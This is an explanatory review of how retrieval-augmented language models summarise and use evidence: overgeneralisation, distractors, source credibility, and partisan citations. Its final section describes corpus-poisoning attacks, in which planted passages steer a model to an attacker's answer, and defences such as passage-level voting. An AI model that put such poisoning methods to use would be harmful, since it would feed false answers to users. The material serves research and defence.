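A summary has to leave things out, and it can become unfaithful by omitting the words that limit a claim. One medical abstract reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary dropped the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

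Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three changes: findings about the study's participants turned into claims about a whole group, past-tense results put in the present tense, and descriptions turned into recommendations. The table shows the percentage of 100 medical abstracts where the original made only limited claims but the newer models' summaries made a broader one.

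| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim across the models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%.

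Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of containing a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so shortening a text doesn't have to remove its qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the plausible but untested explanation that human raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, and that training on their ratings teaches models to write them.

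The study counted a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as a broader claim, without judging whether the evidence justified it, so these percentages don't measure the rate of false medical advice. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equalled the number that switched from past to present tense, whichever prompt the researchers used. All the models in the table now have successors, so the ranking is out of date.

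### Apple's news notifications

Apple's iPhone software summarized news alerts, which were already short. In December 2024 the BBC complained about a summary that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. In January 2025 another summary of a BBC alert said Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had only reached the final. He won the final the next day, but the summary was still unfaithful to the alert. Both summaries appeared under the BBC's name, so readers could easily have blamed the BBC for Apple's mistakes. Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps later that month.

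### What two leaderboards measure

Google built the FACTS Grounding benchmark, and its data-science platform Kaggle runs the tests. Each task gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request it can answer from that document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check the response, which fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or is too vague to answer the request. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

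*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark's first version. The tasks are the same in both versions, so most of the drop to 74.2% probably comes from the new judges and their instructions.

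The judges agree only weakly with people. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had rated. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini failed 17% of the responses people had accepted and passed 51% of those they had rejected, while GPT-5 failed 27% and passed 32%. If the judges made errors at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose responses people always accepted would score about 78%. The best models may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than they appear.

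Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs the other leaderboard. It gives each model a set of articles with the same instruction to summarise them. Its own verifier, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Models had bunched together at the top of the original version, according to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, so Vectara expanded the test from 1,000 articles to over 7,700, including longer and more complex texts from law, medicine and finance. Hallucination rates from the two versions are not comparable. The articles are not public, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test but prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Vectara, give the limitations of current detectors as the reason for adding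 a second leaderboard, FaithJudge.

Error rates on both leaderboards should be lower than in audits of search products, because the model always gets the right document and can't attach the wrong link. But FACTS Grounding fails a whole response for one bad claim, which raises its error rates. If a response has ten claims and each independently has a 97% chance of being supported, only 74% of responses pass. Its scores should therefore be compared with the 41.9% of AI Overviews that were fully supported in Xu and colleagues' audit, not the 89.0% of individual claims that were supported, though the tasks and judges still differ. HHEM gives each summary one overall score, so a small error in a long, otherwise faithful summary might not bring the score below 0.5.

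### Deleting, quoting and rewriting

A system can check a draft against its source and repair it before anyone reads it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways to repair 916 RAGTruth responses that a detector had flagged. After a verifier checked each claim, the system deleted the unsupported ones, replaced them with source text, or rewrote them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the system tried a simpler repair and deleted the claim as a last resort.

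In one response, a model wrote, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deleting the whole sentence removed both details, while rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" kept the supported one.

Three language models then judged the repaired responses. The table shows by how many percentage points each repair reduced the share of responses with unsupported content.

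| | Delete | Replace with source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by Qwen | 39.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Judged by Llama | 26.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Judged by Gemma | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the measured benefit of rewriting ranged from 1.5 to 28.4 points. Gemma flagged almost everything, including 97.7% of the responses that RAGTruth's annotators had marked clean, so its results could hardly show an improvement. Qwen flagged 65.2% of all responses after rewriting and 54.4% after deletion, both lower than the 74.4% of clean responses it had flagged before any repair. Some of its measured improvement must therefore come from removing material that the annotators had accepted.

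The verifier caused much of this unnecessary editing. It caught 86% of the claims that people had marked as unsupported, but people had marked only 40% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean responses. Nobody checked whether the repaired responses were still useful, so the study can't establish which repair readers would prefer.

Replacing a claim with source text guarantees that the wording comes from the source, but the resulting answer may not make sense. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its "scattered and overwhelming" menu. A developer can instead prompt the model to copy relevant quotations before it writes. A program can check the quotations by exact matching, but the model can still drop a qualifier when it summarizes them. Mulakkayala and colleagues used source text only to repair claims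 after they were written, so their results don't show whether quoting first works better.

Rewriting a summary to correct it can also introduce errors. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a system that replaced unsupported names with names from the source. Some replacements created contradictions, and sometimes the source contained no correct name to use.

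Choosing between two drafts requires no editing, and the evidence for it is stronger because people had labelled the errors. Niu and colleagues used a detector trained on RAGTruth to choose between responses from two small models. Random choice gave an error in 52.4% of cases, and picking the response with fewer detected errors lowered this to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no detected errors lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 requests unanswered. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same rule cut the rate from 9.8% to 4.8% and left only two requests unanswered.

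## Why do models misuse evidence they have retrieved?

Unlike a summarising test, which gives a model the right document, a search system may return passages that lack the answer, contain only part of it, or make it hard to find among pages on the same topic. Some search tools return only short previews, called snippets, and leave the model to decide which pages to open. The model's answer can therefore be wrong even if every passage is true.

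### Where the answer sits in the prompt

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models real Google queries, each with 20 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They varied that passage's position in the list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | No passages | Right passage alone | Right passage 1st of 20 | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
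|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the U-shaped curve that made "Lost in the Middle" well known. When the answer was in the tenth of 20 passages, the model was less accurate than with no passages. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about 4 points with the answer's position, but even at the best position it was 16 points lower than when the model received only the passage containing the answer.

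*HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found a different curve. Models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and in long inputs they often did better with the middle than with the start. Training can also reduce the problem. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model improved substantially after training on questions whose answers could be anywhere in a long text. These results cover models up to 2024, so they don't show the curve for the leading models of 2026.

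Position may matter less in practice than in these tests. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, used passages from ordinary retrieval and found only a marginal effect. For over 60% of queries, the top ten passages included at least one that was highly misleading. A poor position reduces the influence of misleading passages as well as useful ones, so the harm and benefit partly cancel. Ordering passages to suit the model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them.

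Adding more passages also brings diminishing returns. In the 2023 study, going from 20 retrieved passages to 50 improved accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3, even though the larger set contained answers to more of the questions.

### Why related passages mislead

A distractor is a retrieved passage that is on topic but doesn't contain the answer. If someone asks about the colour of Napoleon's horse, a passage about Joséphine's horse is a distractor. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 56.4% of questions correctly when it had only the passage containing the answer. Adding one distractor lowered this to 42.8%, and adding ten lowered it to 37.2%.

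Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading an individual passage is. They gave a model a question q and an irrelevant passage p, and told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The score is:

distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE" given q and p

A typical distractor for the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" is a passage that gives the birth date of his son Robert. It can mislead both the retriever and the model because it has the right surname and the right kind of answer. Irrelevant passages ranked near the top had higher scores than those ranked lower. Adding a reranker raised the average score of irrelevant passages in the top five, because a passage that gets through two rounds of ranking usually looks very much like an answer.

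Part of the explanation may be contextual entrainment, the tendency of words in the prompt to become more probable in the output. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, asked models to complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of". Putting the word "Asia" in front made "Asia" a more probable answer. An unrelated word such as "Promotion" also became more probable when it was put there. These words usually started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and a mention could multiply them by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The experiments covered GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Switching off 3–10% of a model's attention heads removed most of the effect.

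A rough calculation suggests why entrainment does more harm with related text. Suppose mentioning a word multiplies its odds by 50. A random word with a probability of 0.001% would rise to about 0.05%, so it would still almost never be the answer. A plausible wrong answer with a probability of 5% would rise to about 72%. The calculation assumes the same multiplier for both words and ignores any boost to the correct answer.

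Related text can also help without containing the answer. Llama 3.1 favoured words like "love" and "football" to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but switched to "Spanish" when the prompt was preceded by a sentence saying that Russia's primary language is Russian.

### The dispute over random documents

*The Power of Noise* also reported that adding random documents could raise accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms. In that case, adding 15 random documents to four retrieved ones raised the share of questions answered correctly from 18.7% to 25.3%. In one example, a model was asked who owned the *Millennium Falcon* before Han Solo. It answered "Han Solo" when given only the right passage, but correctly answered "Lando Calrissian" when passages about a novelist and Android software came first. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that a model's attention may sometimes settle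 on too few words and that random text spreads it out, but they left a full explanation to later research.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the gain from adding random documents and traced much of it to the prompt. The original instructions asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the documents didn't contain one. The original setup also cut off replies after 15 tokens and left out the formatting that chat models expect. In this setup, Llama 3 scored 14.6% when given only the right passage, largely because it wrote placeholders such as blanks to fill in. Adding 12 random documents raised its score to 68.7%.

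The researchers then added the chat formatting, allowed 100 tokens, and removed the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option from the instructions. Llama 3 now scored 87.0% with the right passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random documents added. The other four models also lost 0.2 to 2.6 points when random documents were added, so the documents had mostly been compensating for a bad prompt.

This doesn't fully settle the dispute, because the improved prompts were tested only with the right passage present, whereas the 35% gain came from ordinary retrieval, where that passage is often missing. With a differently worded instruction, one model still gained about 2 points. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) found that some kinds of noise, including ungrammatical text, improved accuracy, but *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) found that adding noisy documents made both answers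 and citations worse, however similar the documents were to the question. The evidence for padding prompts with random text is therefore weak.

### When the passages hold only part of the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated cases where the retrieved passages lack the answer from cases where the model fails to use it. They call passages sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question. For "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because it could mean Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

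This label doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can apply it while answering a user. It doesn't establish that the passages are true. On 115 examples that people had labelled, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the right label 93% of the time. Checking whether the passages contained the reference answer gave the right label 81% of the time.

Models refused fewer questions when they had retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Many of the additional answers were correct, and overall accuracy improved. But when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of refusing.

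Partial evidence can lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have declined to answer. Take a question about which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text lists the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles. Once the model has an actress's name, it may supply the role from parametric memory, which may be wrong.

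Models can answer worse with the wrong passages than with none. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 12.0–14.4 for overlap with the reference answer when the retriever missed the right passage, and 16.9–19.3 on the same questions with no passages. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the model declining to answer instead of using what it remembered.

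### Search results that the model never opens

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied what happens when models answer from snippets. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as footballers' clubs, company revenues and drug-label warnings. Their main test of a commercial product used GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with OpenAI's own web search. Luna searched in all 1,747 episodes but opened a page in 46.4% of them. In one episode, it received 18 results, opened none, and confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier.

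To compare models on the same evidence, the researchers saved ten search results, with titles, addresses and snippets, for each of 223 facts. Models received the same ten results for a fact whatever they searched for, and the results always included a page with the current answer. The researchers tested Luna and six configurations of open models, which could open up to five pages per question. Without search tools, the models judged only 46–58% of claims correctly. Search raised this by 27 to 42 percentage points.

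Across all the models, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers where the model opened and cited a page. For sports facts, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. Sports snippets were often ambiguous because 72% of menus showed the new club and 70% showed the old one. The pooled comparison exaggerates the benefit of opening pages if weaker models also open fewer of them. Qwen3-8b, for example, had the lowest accuracy on open questions and answered from snippets 76% of the time.

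Another experiment kept the claims the same and changed the evidence. Each of the 50 claims named an athlete's former club as the current one. The table shows how often three models accepted these false claims. Totals vary because some replies were empty.

| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search menu | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
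| Athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma's errors disappeared when it had the page. Qwen accepted far more false claims with the search menu than with no evidence. This resembles the effect of partial evidence that Joren and colleagues describe. Opening more pages doesn't guarantee better answers. With the saved menus, Luna answered without opening a page only 9.9% of the time, but it was slightly less accurate on open questions than in the commercial set-up (91.8% versus 93.5%).

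Walters and colleagues also examined why models sometimes gave the old club even when given the right page. They compared each club's score inside the model with and without the page. In failed cases, the page raised the new club's score but lowered the old club's score much less than in successful cases. With Qwen, the new club was often ahead in earlier layers but lost its lead near the end. The model had therefore processed the new information but given it too little weight. This doesn't prove what caused the failure, because the researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the answer changed. Their prompts also stated the old club as a fact, so contextual entrainment may have contributed as well as memory.

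### What the remedies gain and cost

The studies measured remedies on different models and tasks, so their figures don't give a ranking.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rerank passages | Irrelevant passages in the top five become more misleading on average | A second model scores the candidates |
| Train with hard distractors | Accuracy up to 7.5% higher than with ordinary RAG training data | Access to the model's weights and a new training set |
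| Grade passages and decline risky questions | 2–10% more of the answers given are correct | Extra model calls and unanswered questions |
| Put the full page in the prompt | Gemma's accepted false claims fall from 14 to 0 of 50 | A longer prompt, and the system must find the right page |
| Repeat the question after each opened page | 41 of 157 failed checks become correct | A few more tokens per page |

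The reranking result covers only irrelevant passages, but a reranker also moves useful passages up, so it can still improve accuracy overall. Amiraz and colleagues obtained the training gain by collecting distractors from several retrieval methods and having a language model write others. These distractors were harder training examples than ordinary search results.

Declining every question whose passages are graded insufficient would lose many right answers, because models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues combined the grade with the model's own estimate of whether it was right, and had the model decline when the combined score fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered. For one model on the hardest dataset, the grade added nothing to the model's own estimate. Training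 models to write "I don't know" was less reliable, because the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

Repeating the question takes little compute, but the researchers tried it only on checks that had already failed. Some of these might have succeeded on a second attempt without it, and the experiment can't show whether repetition would turn correct answers into wrong ones.

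## Can models tell reliable sources from weak ones?

Retrievers rank passages by how well they match a question, not by how likely they are to be true, so the old guidebook on the Eiffel Tower could outrank a newer page. Web search engines also use signs of quality, such as how many other sites link to a page. But on a topic that few people have written about, a poor page can still rank first because it has little competition.

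A model could correct for unreliable search results if it can judge the pages it reads. It may have the publisher's name, the date, any references, the writing style and whether the pages agree. Some systems pass on only the text, without the publisher's name or date. All of these signals can mislead. Anyone can add references or choose a name that sounds like a local newspaper, and ten pages may agree only because nine copied the other one.

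### Contested questions and edited pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested which passages models follow when web pages disagree. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find pages on both sides. A model then read one passage supporting each answer and had to answer the question using only those two passages. A passage's win rate is how often the model gave the answer that passage supported, across many such pairings.

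For four of the five models, passages closer in meaning to the question won clearly more often. A passage's readability made no difference. The researchers then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral left the win rate about the same or lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when the passage began with "The following text is about the question:" followed by the question, although this adds no evidence.

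Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people care about. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. The comparison with people comes from earlier studies of website credibility, and nobody asked people to judge these passages. A language model wrote the edits, so the added references were probably invented, and the models may have been right to ignore them. The prompts also included no web addresses or dates, and all five models are now long out of date.

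Asking models to judge a passage directly didn't solve the problem. When they rated single passages from 1 to 5 for convincingness, their ratings had little relation to which passages they followed.

### The same facts under different names

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, kept the facts the same and changed only the named source. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or company that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The sources were also invented, so the models couldn't know their reputations. The researchers measured how naming the sources changed the probability of the first table's answer:

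source preference = probability with sources named − probability without

A model might give the first of two answers a probability of 50% without sources. If that rises to 60% when a government agency backs the first answer and a social media user backs the second, the model's preference for the agency over the user is 10 percentage points.

All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also had an advantage. So models do respond to the source of information, at least when the system includes its name. The experiment couldn't test whether this makes their answers more accurate, because none of the facts were real.

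Repeating a claim was enough to override models' preference for official sources. The researchers gave models a government table and a social media claim that contradicted it, and presented the claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Which source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | social media |
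| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | social media |
| One table credited to two users | 6.2 points | government |

A claim gains some support when a second user makes it, but not when the same user repeats it. The models responded strongly to repeated text and only weakly to a second user's name, which is nearly the opposite of how they should weigh the evidence.

A rough calculation shows how much the independence of sources should matter. Suppose one page supports a yes answer to a question, and pages of its kind are right 70% of the time. Two other pages support no, and pages of their kind are right 60% of the time. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the pages are independent, the odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for yes against (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 for no, so yes has a 51% chance of being right. If one of the two pages supporting no copied the other, the copy adds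 no evidence, and yes has a 61% chance. To distinguish these cases, a system needs information about where each page's content came from.

Schuster and colleagues also let the models decline to choose by adding the option "Can't be answered", but seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, whether or not the tables named their sources. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and did not let the models reason before answering, so commercial assistants may do better.

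### Glue, rocks and retracted papers

Within days of their American launch in May 2024, Google's AI Overviews made two well-known mistakes by faithfully repeating unreliable sources. One overview suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, an idea from an old joke on Reddit. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day, advice from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

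Liz Reid, Google's head of search, said that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread, so there was little serious material to find. A geology software company had also reposted the *Onion* article on its website, and the company's name made the page look more reliable because a geology company seems a sensible source on rocks. Google said it had improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited satire, and reduced its use of forum posts where they could give misleading advice. The low share of user-generated pages that Xu and colleagues found in overviews in 2026 is consistent with that last change.

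Retracted papers are harder to recognise because their text usually looks like that of any other paper. A journal may post the retraction notice on a separate page, and copies elsewhere may not carry it. In September 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported asking four AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited five of them, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the tools mentioned the retractions. Consensus then added better retraction data to its search engine and cited only five in a later test, which suggests that it had mainly lacked that data.

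### Partisan sites in election answers

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested whether seven chatbots would cite "pink slime" sites. These sites resemble independent local newspapers but have political backers they don't make clear to readers. NewsGuard's analysts asked the chatbots about candidates and issues that 12 such sites, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, had covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one pink slime site. Only one answer noted that the source was partisan.

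The rate ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok, or 17 and 7 of the 24 answers each chatbot gave. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the five chatbots in between could be. NewsGuard chose topics that these sites had written about, so the 48.2% isn't an estimate for election questions in general. A partisan site can also describe a candidate's record correctly, so the figure isn't an error rate.

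According to 聯合新聞網's *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*, a Taiwanese news report, Microsoft said that its Copilot assistant answers from high-quality search results and encourages people to check the sources. Checking them may not help much. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) credits a real local outlet, the Juneau Independent, with identifying the political groups behind two of the cited sites, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, so a reader would have needed that reporting as well as the cited page.

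NewsGuard's own analysts wrote the audit, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But a separate test by the American broadcaster NPR found something similar. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes 37 linked websites that went up on 15 September. When reporters asked ChatGPT 37 questions about races the sites covered, it cited at least one of the sites in 19 answers. The reporters asked each question only once, so the exact rate is uncertain.

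Gemini cited none of the sites in NPR's test, although it had cited pink slime sites in 41.7% of its answers in NewsGuard's test. The two tests used different sites and questions, so Gemini hasn't necessarily improved. The sites in NPR's test were also missing from the first page of Google's ordinary results, which suggests the search ranking kept them out before Gemini had to judge them.

A chatbot's choice of sources can also change quickly. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) quotes *The Washington Post* on tests it ran. Claude at first used established voter guides run by nonprofits, but in the second round it often linked to the Ballot Brief, an AI-built site controlled by one man.

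### State media and published corrections

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that 35% of answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. The rate was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok.

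These figures should be read with some caution. Global Times is a poor source on whether a Chinese policy works but a reasonable one on how Beijing defends it, and both uses count equally in a citation tally. A chatbot can also cite state media without repeating false claims, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots handled such claims better than expected. Forum AI sells evaluation, so it benefits from showing that models need it. One of its experts calls the answers "expert-judged" in the Anchor Change newsletter *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, but The Straits Times reports that an AI model built with experts' input graded them. Anthropic asked to review the underlying data.

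Publishing a correction doesn't reliably fix models' answers. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after it published articles about them. The earlier errors could be due to a lack of good pages. The later errors occurred when a correct page existed, so the systems must have failed to search for it, ranked it too low, or given it too little weight. These failures need different remedies, and an audit of answers alone can't distinguish them.

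### Prompts, labels and lists

Schuster and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which is to instruct the model to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and to ignore mere repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the models' original preferences.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once, and they added a prompt about credibility. Before these changes, repeating an unsourced claim shifted the model's preference between that claim and a government one by 45.9 points. Afterward, the shift was 9.6 points, and the model kept about three quarters of its original preference for the government source. The method makes a model consistent but does not correct mistakes in its original ranking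 of sources.

Reliability labels can give a model information that the page leaves out. NewsGuard's extension shows its labels to the reader after the chatbot has written the answer, but a system could put them in the prompt instead. Schuster and colleagues cite 2024 work that trained models to use credibility information as they write. But labels for whole websites are crude, since a good newspaper publishes some bad articles. They also take time to produce, and ChatGPT was citing the sites in NPR's test less than six weeks after those sites appeared.

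A list of trusted sites avoids that delay because it excludes every new site by default, including honest ones. Wan and colleagues suggest restricting retrieval in this way but didn't test it. The main drawback would probably be unanswered questions. When NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates, ChatGPT cited the disguised network every time. Few reporters cover such races, so a system limited to established outlets might find nothing to cite. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes some chatbots' citations of Kremlin-linked sites to the same shortage of credible pages. Gemini avoided the network entirely but declined to answer seven of NPR's 37 questions.

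### Who decides what counts as reliable?

Any list of reliable sources depends on the judgement of whoever wrote it. People disagree about which websites are credible, and Wan and colleagues note that users may not want a model choosing for them whom to trust. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. In an old experiment they cite, Americans trusted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, so a rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would have failed. Interest groups can influence official bodies, and people with little power may know things that institutions ignore. Ratings can also disagree, as they did in Xu and colleagues' audit.

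A retrieval system without a list of trusted sources still selects some sources over others. Ranking by relevance favours whoever publishes the most pages that match likely questions, so a political network can outrank a local newspaper. A published list at least lets people see and dispute the selection.

This is a good argument against treating relevance as neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular list. The objection is also much weaker against labels that state a checkable fact, such as that a journal has retracted a paper, an article is satire, or a political group funds a site. A chatbot could include those facts beside its citations without ranking anyone's opinions. That would have been a large change on election questions, where only one of NewsGuard's 168 answers did so.

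## Who can influence what a model retrieves?

Satirical articles and retracted papers mislead models by accident, but some people try to influence models deliberately. Propagandists publish false claims in bulk for models to repeat, and companies rewrite product pages so that chatbots will recommend their products. As machine-written text becomes more common, it can also change what models read without anyone intending it, because some retrievers rank it above similar text written by people.

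### Planting a false answer

Corpus poisoning means planting documents in a collection so that a system retrieves them and repeats false content. According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a planted text must meet two conditions. The retriever has to select it for the attacker's target question, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. These conditions correspond to the two terms of the RAG formula, p(z|x) and p(y|x,z), so a text has little effect if either probability is low. In one test, the retriever almost always selected planted texts that contained nothing to change the model's answer, and the attack succeeded on only 1–3% of questions.

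For each question, the researchers added five texts that met both conditions to a collection of 2.7 million passages, and a system built on Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The attacker needed to know the question and be able to add text to the collection, but didn't need to read the collection or have access to the model.

The 97% depends heavily on how much of the prompt the attacker controlled. The system retrieved only five passages per question, and nearly all were planted. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one passage per question, again with five retrieved. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model endorsed the false answer on 42% of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The rate was 35% on HotpotQA,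 whose questions require facts from two articles. Neither study is a good guide to the open web, where a planted page must also rank well in a search engine that considers more than the page's wording.

### Outvoting a bad passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG. The system has the model answer the question from each passage alone, then combines the answers.

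Suppose a search for the highest mountain returns ten passages. Six name Everest, three don't answer the question, and a planted one names Mount Fuji. In an ordinary prompt, the model reads all ten together, so the planted passage can affect how it treats the rest. In RobustRAG, the model answers from each passage separately, so the planted passage affects only one answer out of ten. The system then counts how many answers contain each keyword. Everest gets six votes and Fuji gets one, however often the planted passage repeats the name. The system drops the keywords with few votes, and the model writes a final answer from the rest.

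When one of ten passages was planted, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answering news questions gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 15% with keyword voting. Without a planted passage, voting was about as accurate as the ordinary prompt (71% and 69%). Xiang and colleagues also proved that the model would answer 38% of the questions correctly whatever a single malicious passage contained. Such a proof is more useful than a test result because it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary prompt.

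Voting works only while the genuine passages that contain the answer outnumber the planted ones, so on an obscure question two planted pages can outvote the only correct one. When five of the ten passages were planted, the provable protection fell to zero. Voting is also less reliable when no single passage contains the whole answer, as with the earlier question about the architect of the world's tallest structure.

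The count also treats every passage as independent, even if one person wrote several of them. Removing near-identical copies only partly solves this. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) report that planted passages with varied wording got past filters that caught every exact copy, and misled models far more often than the copies did.

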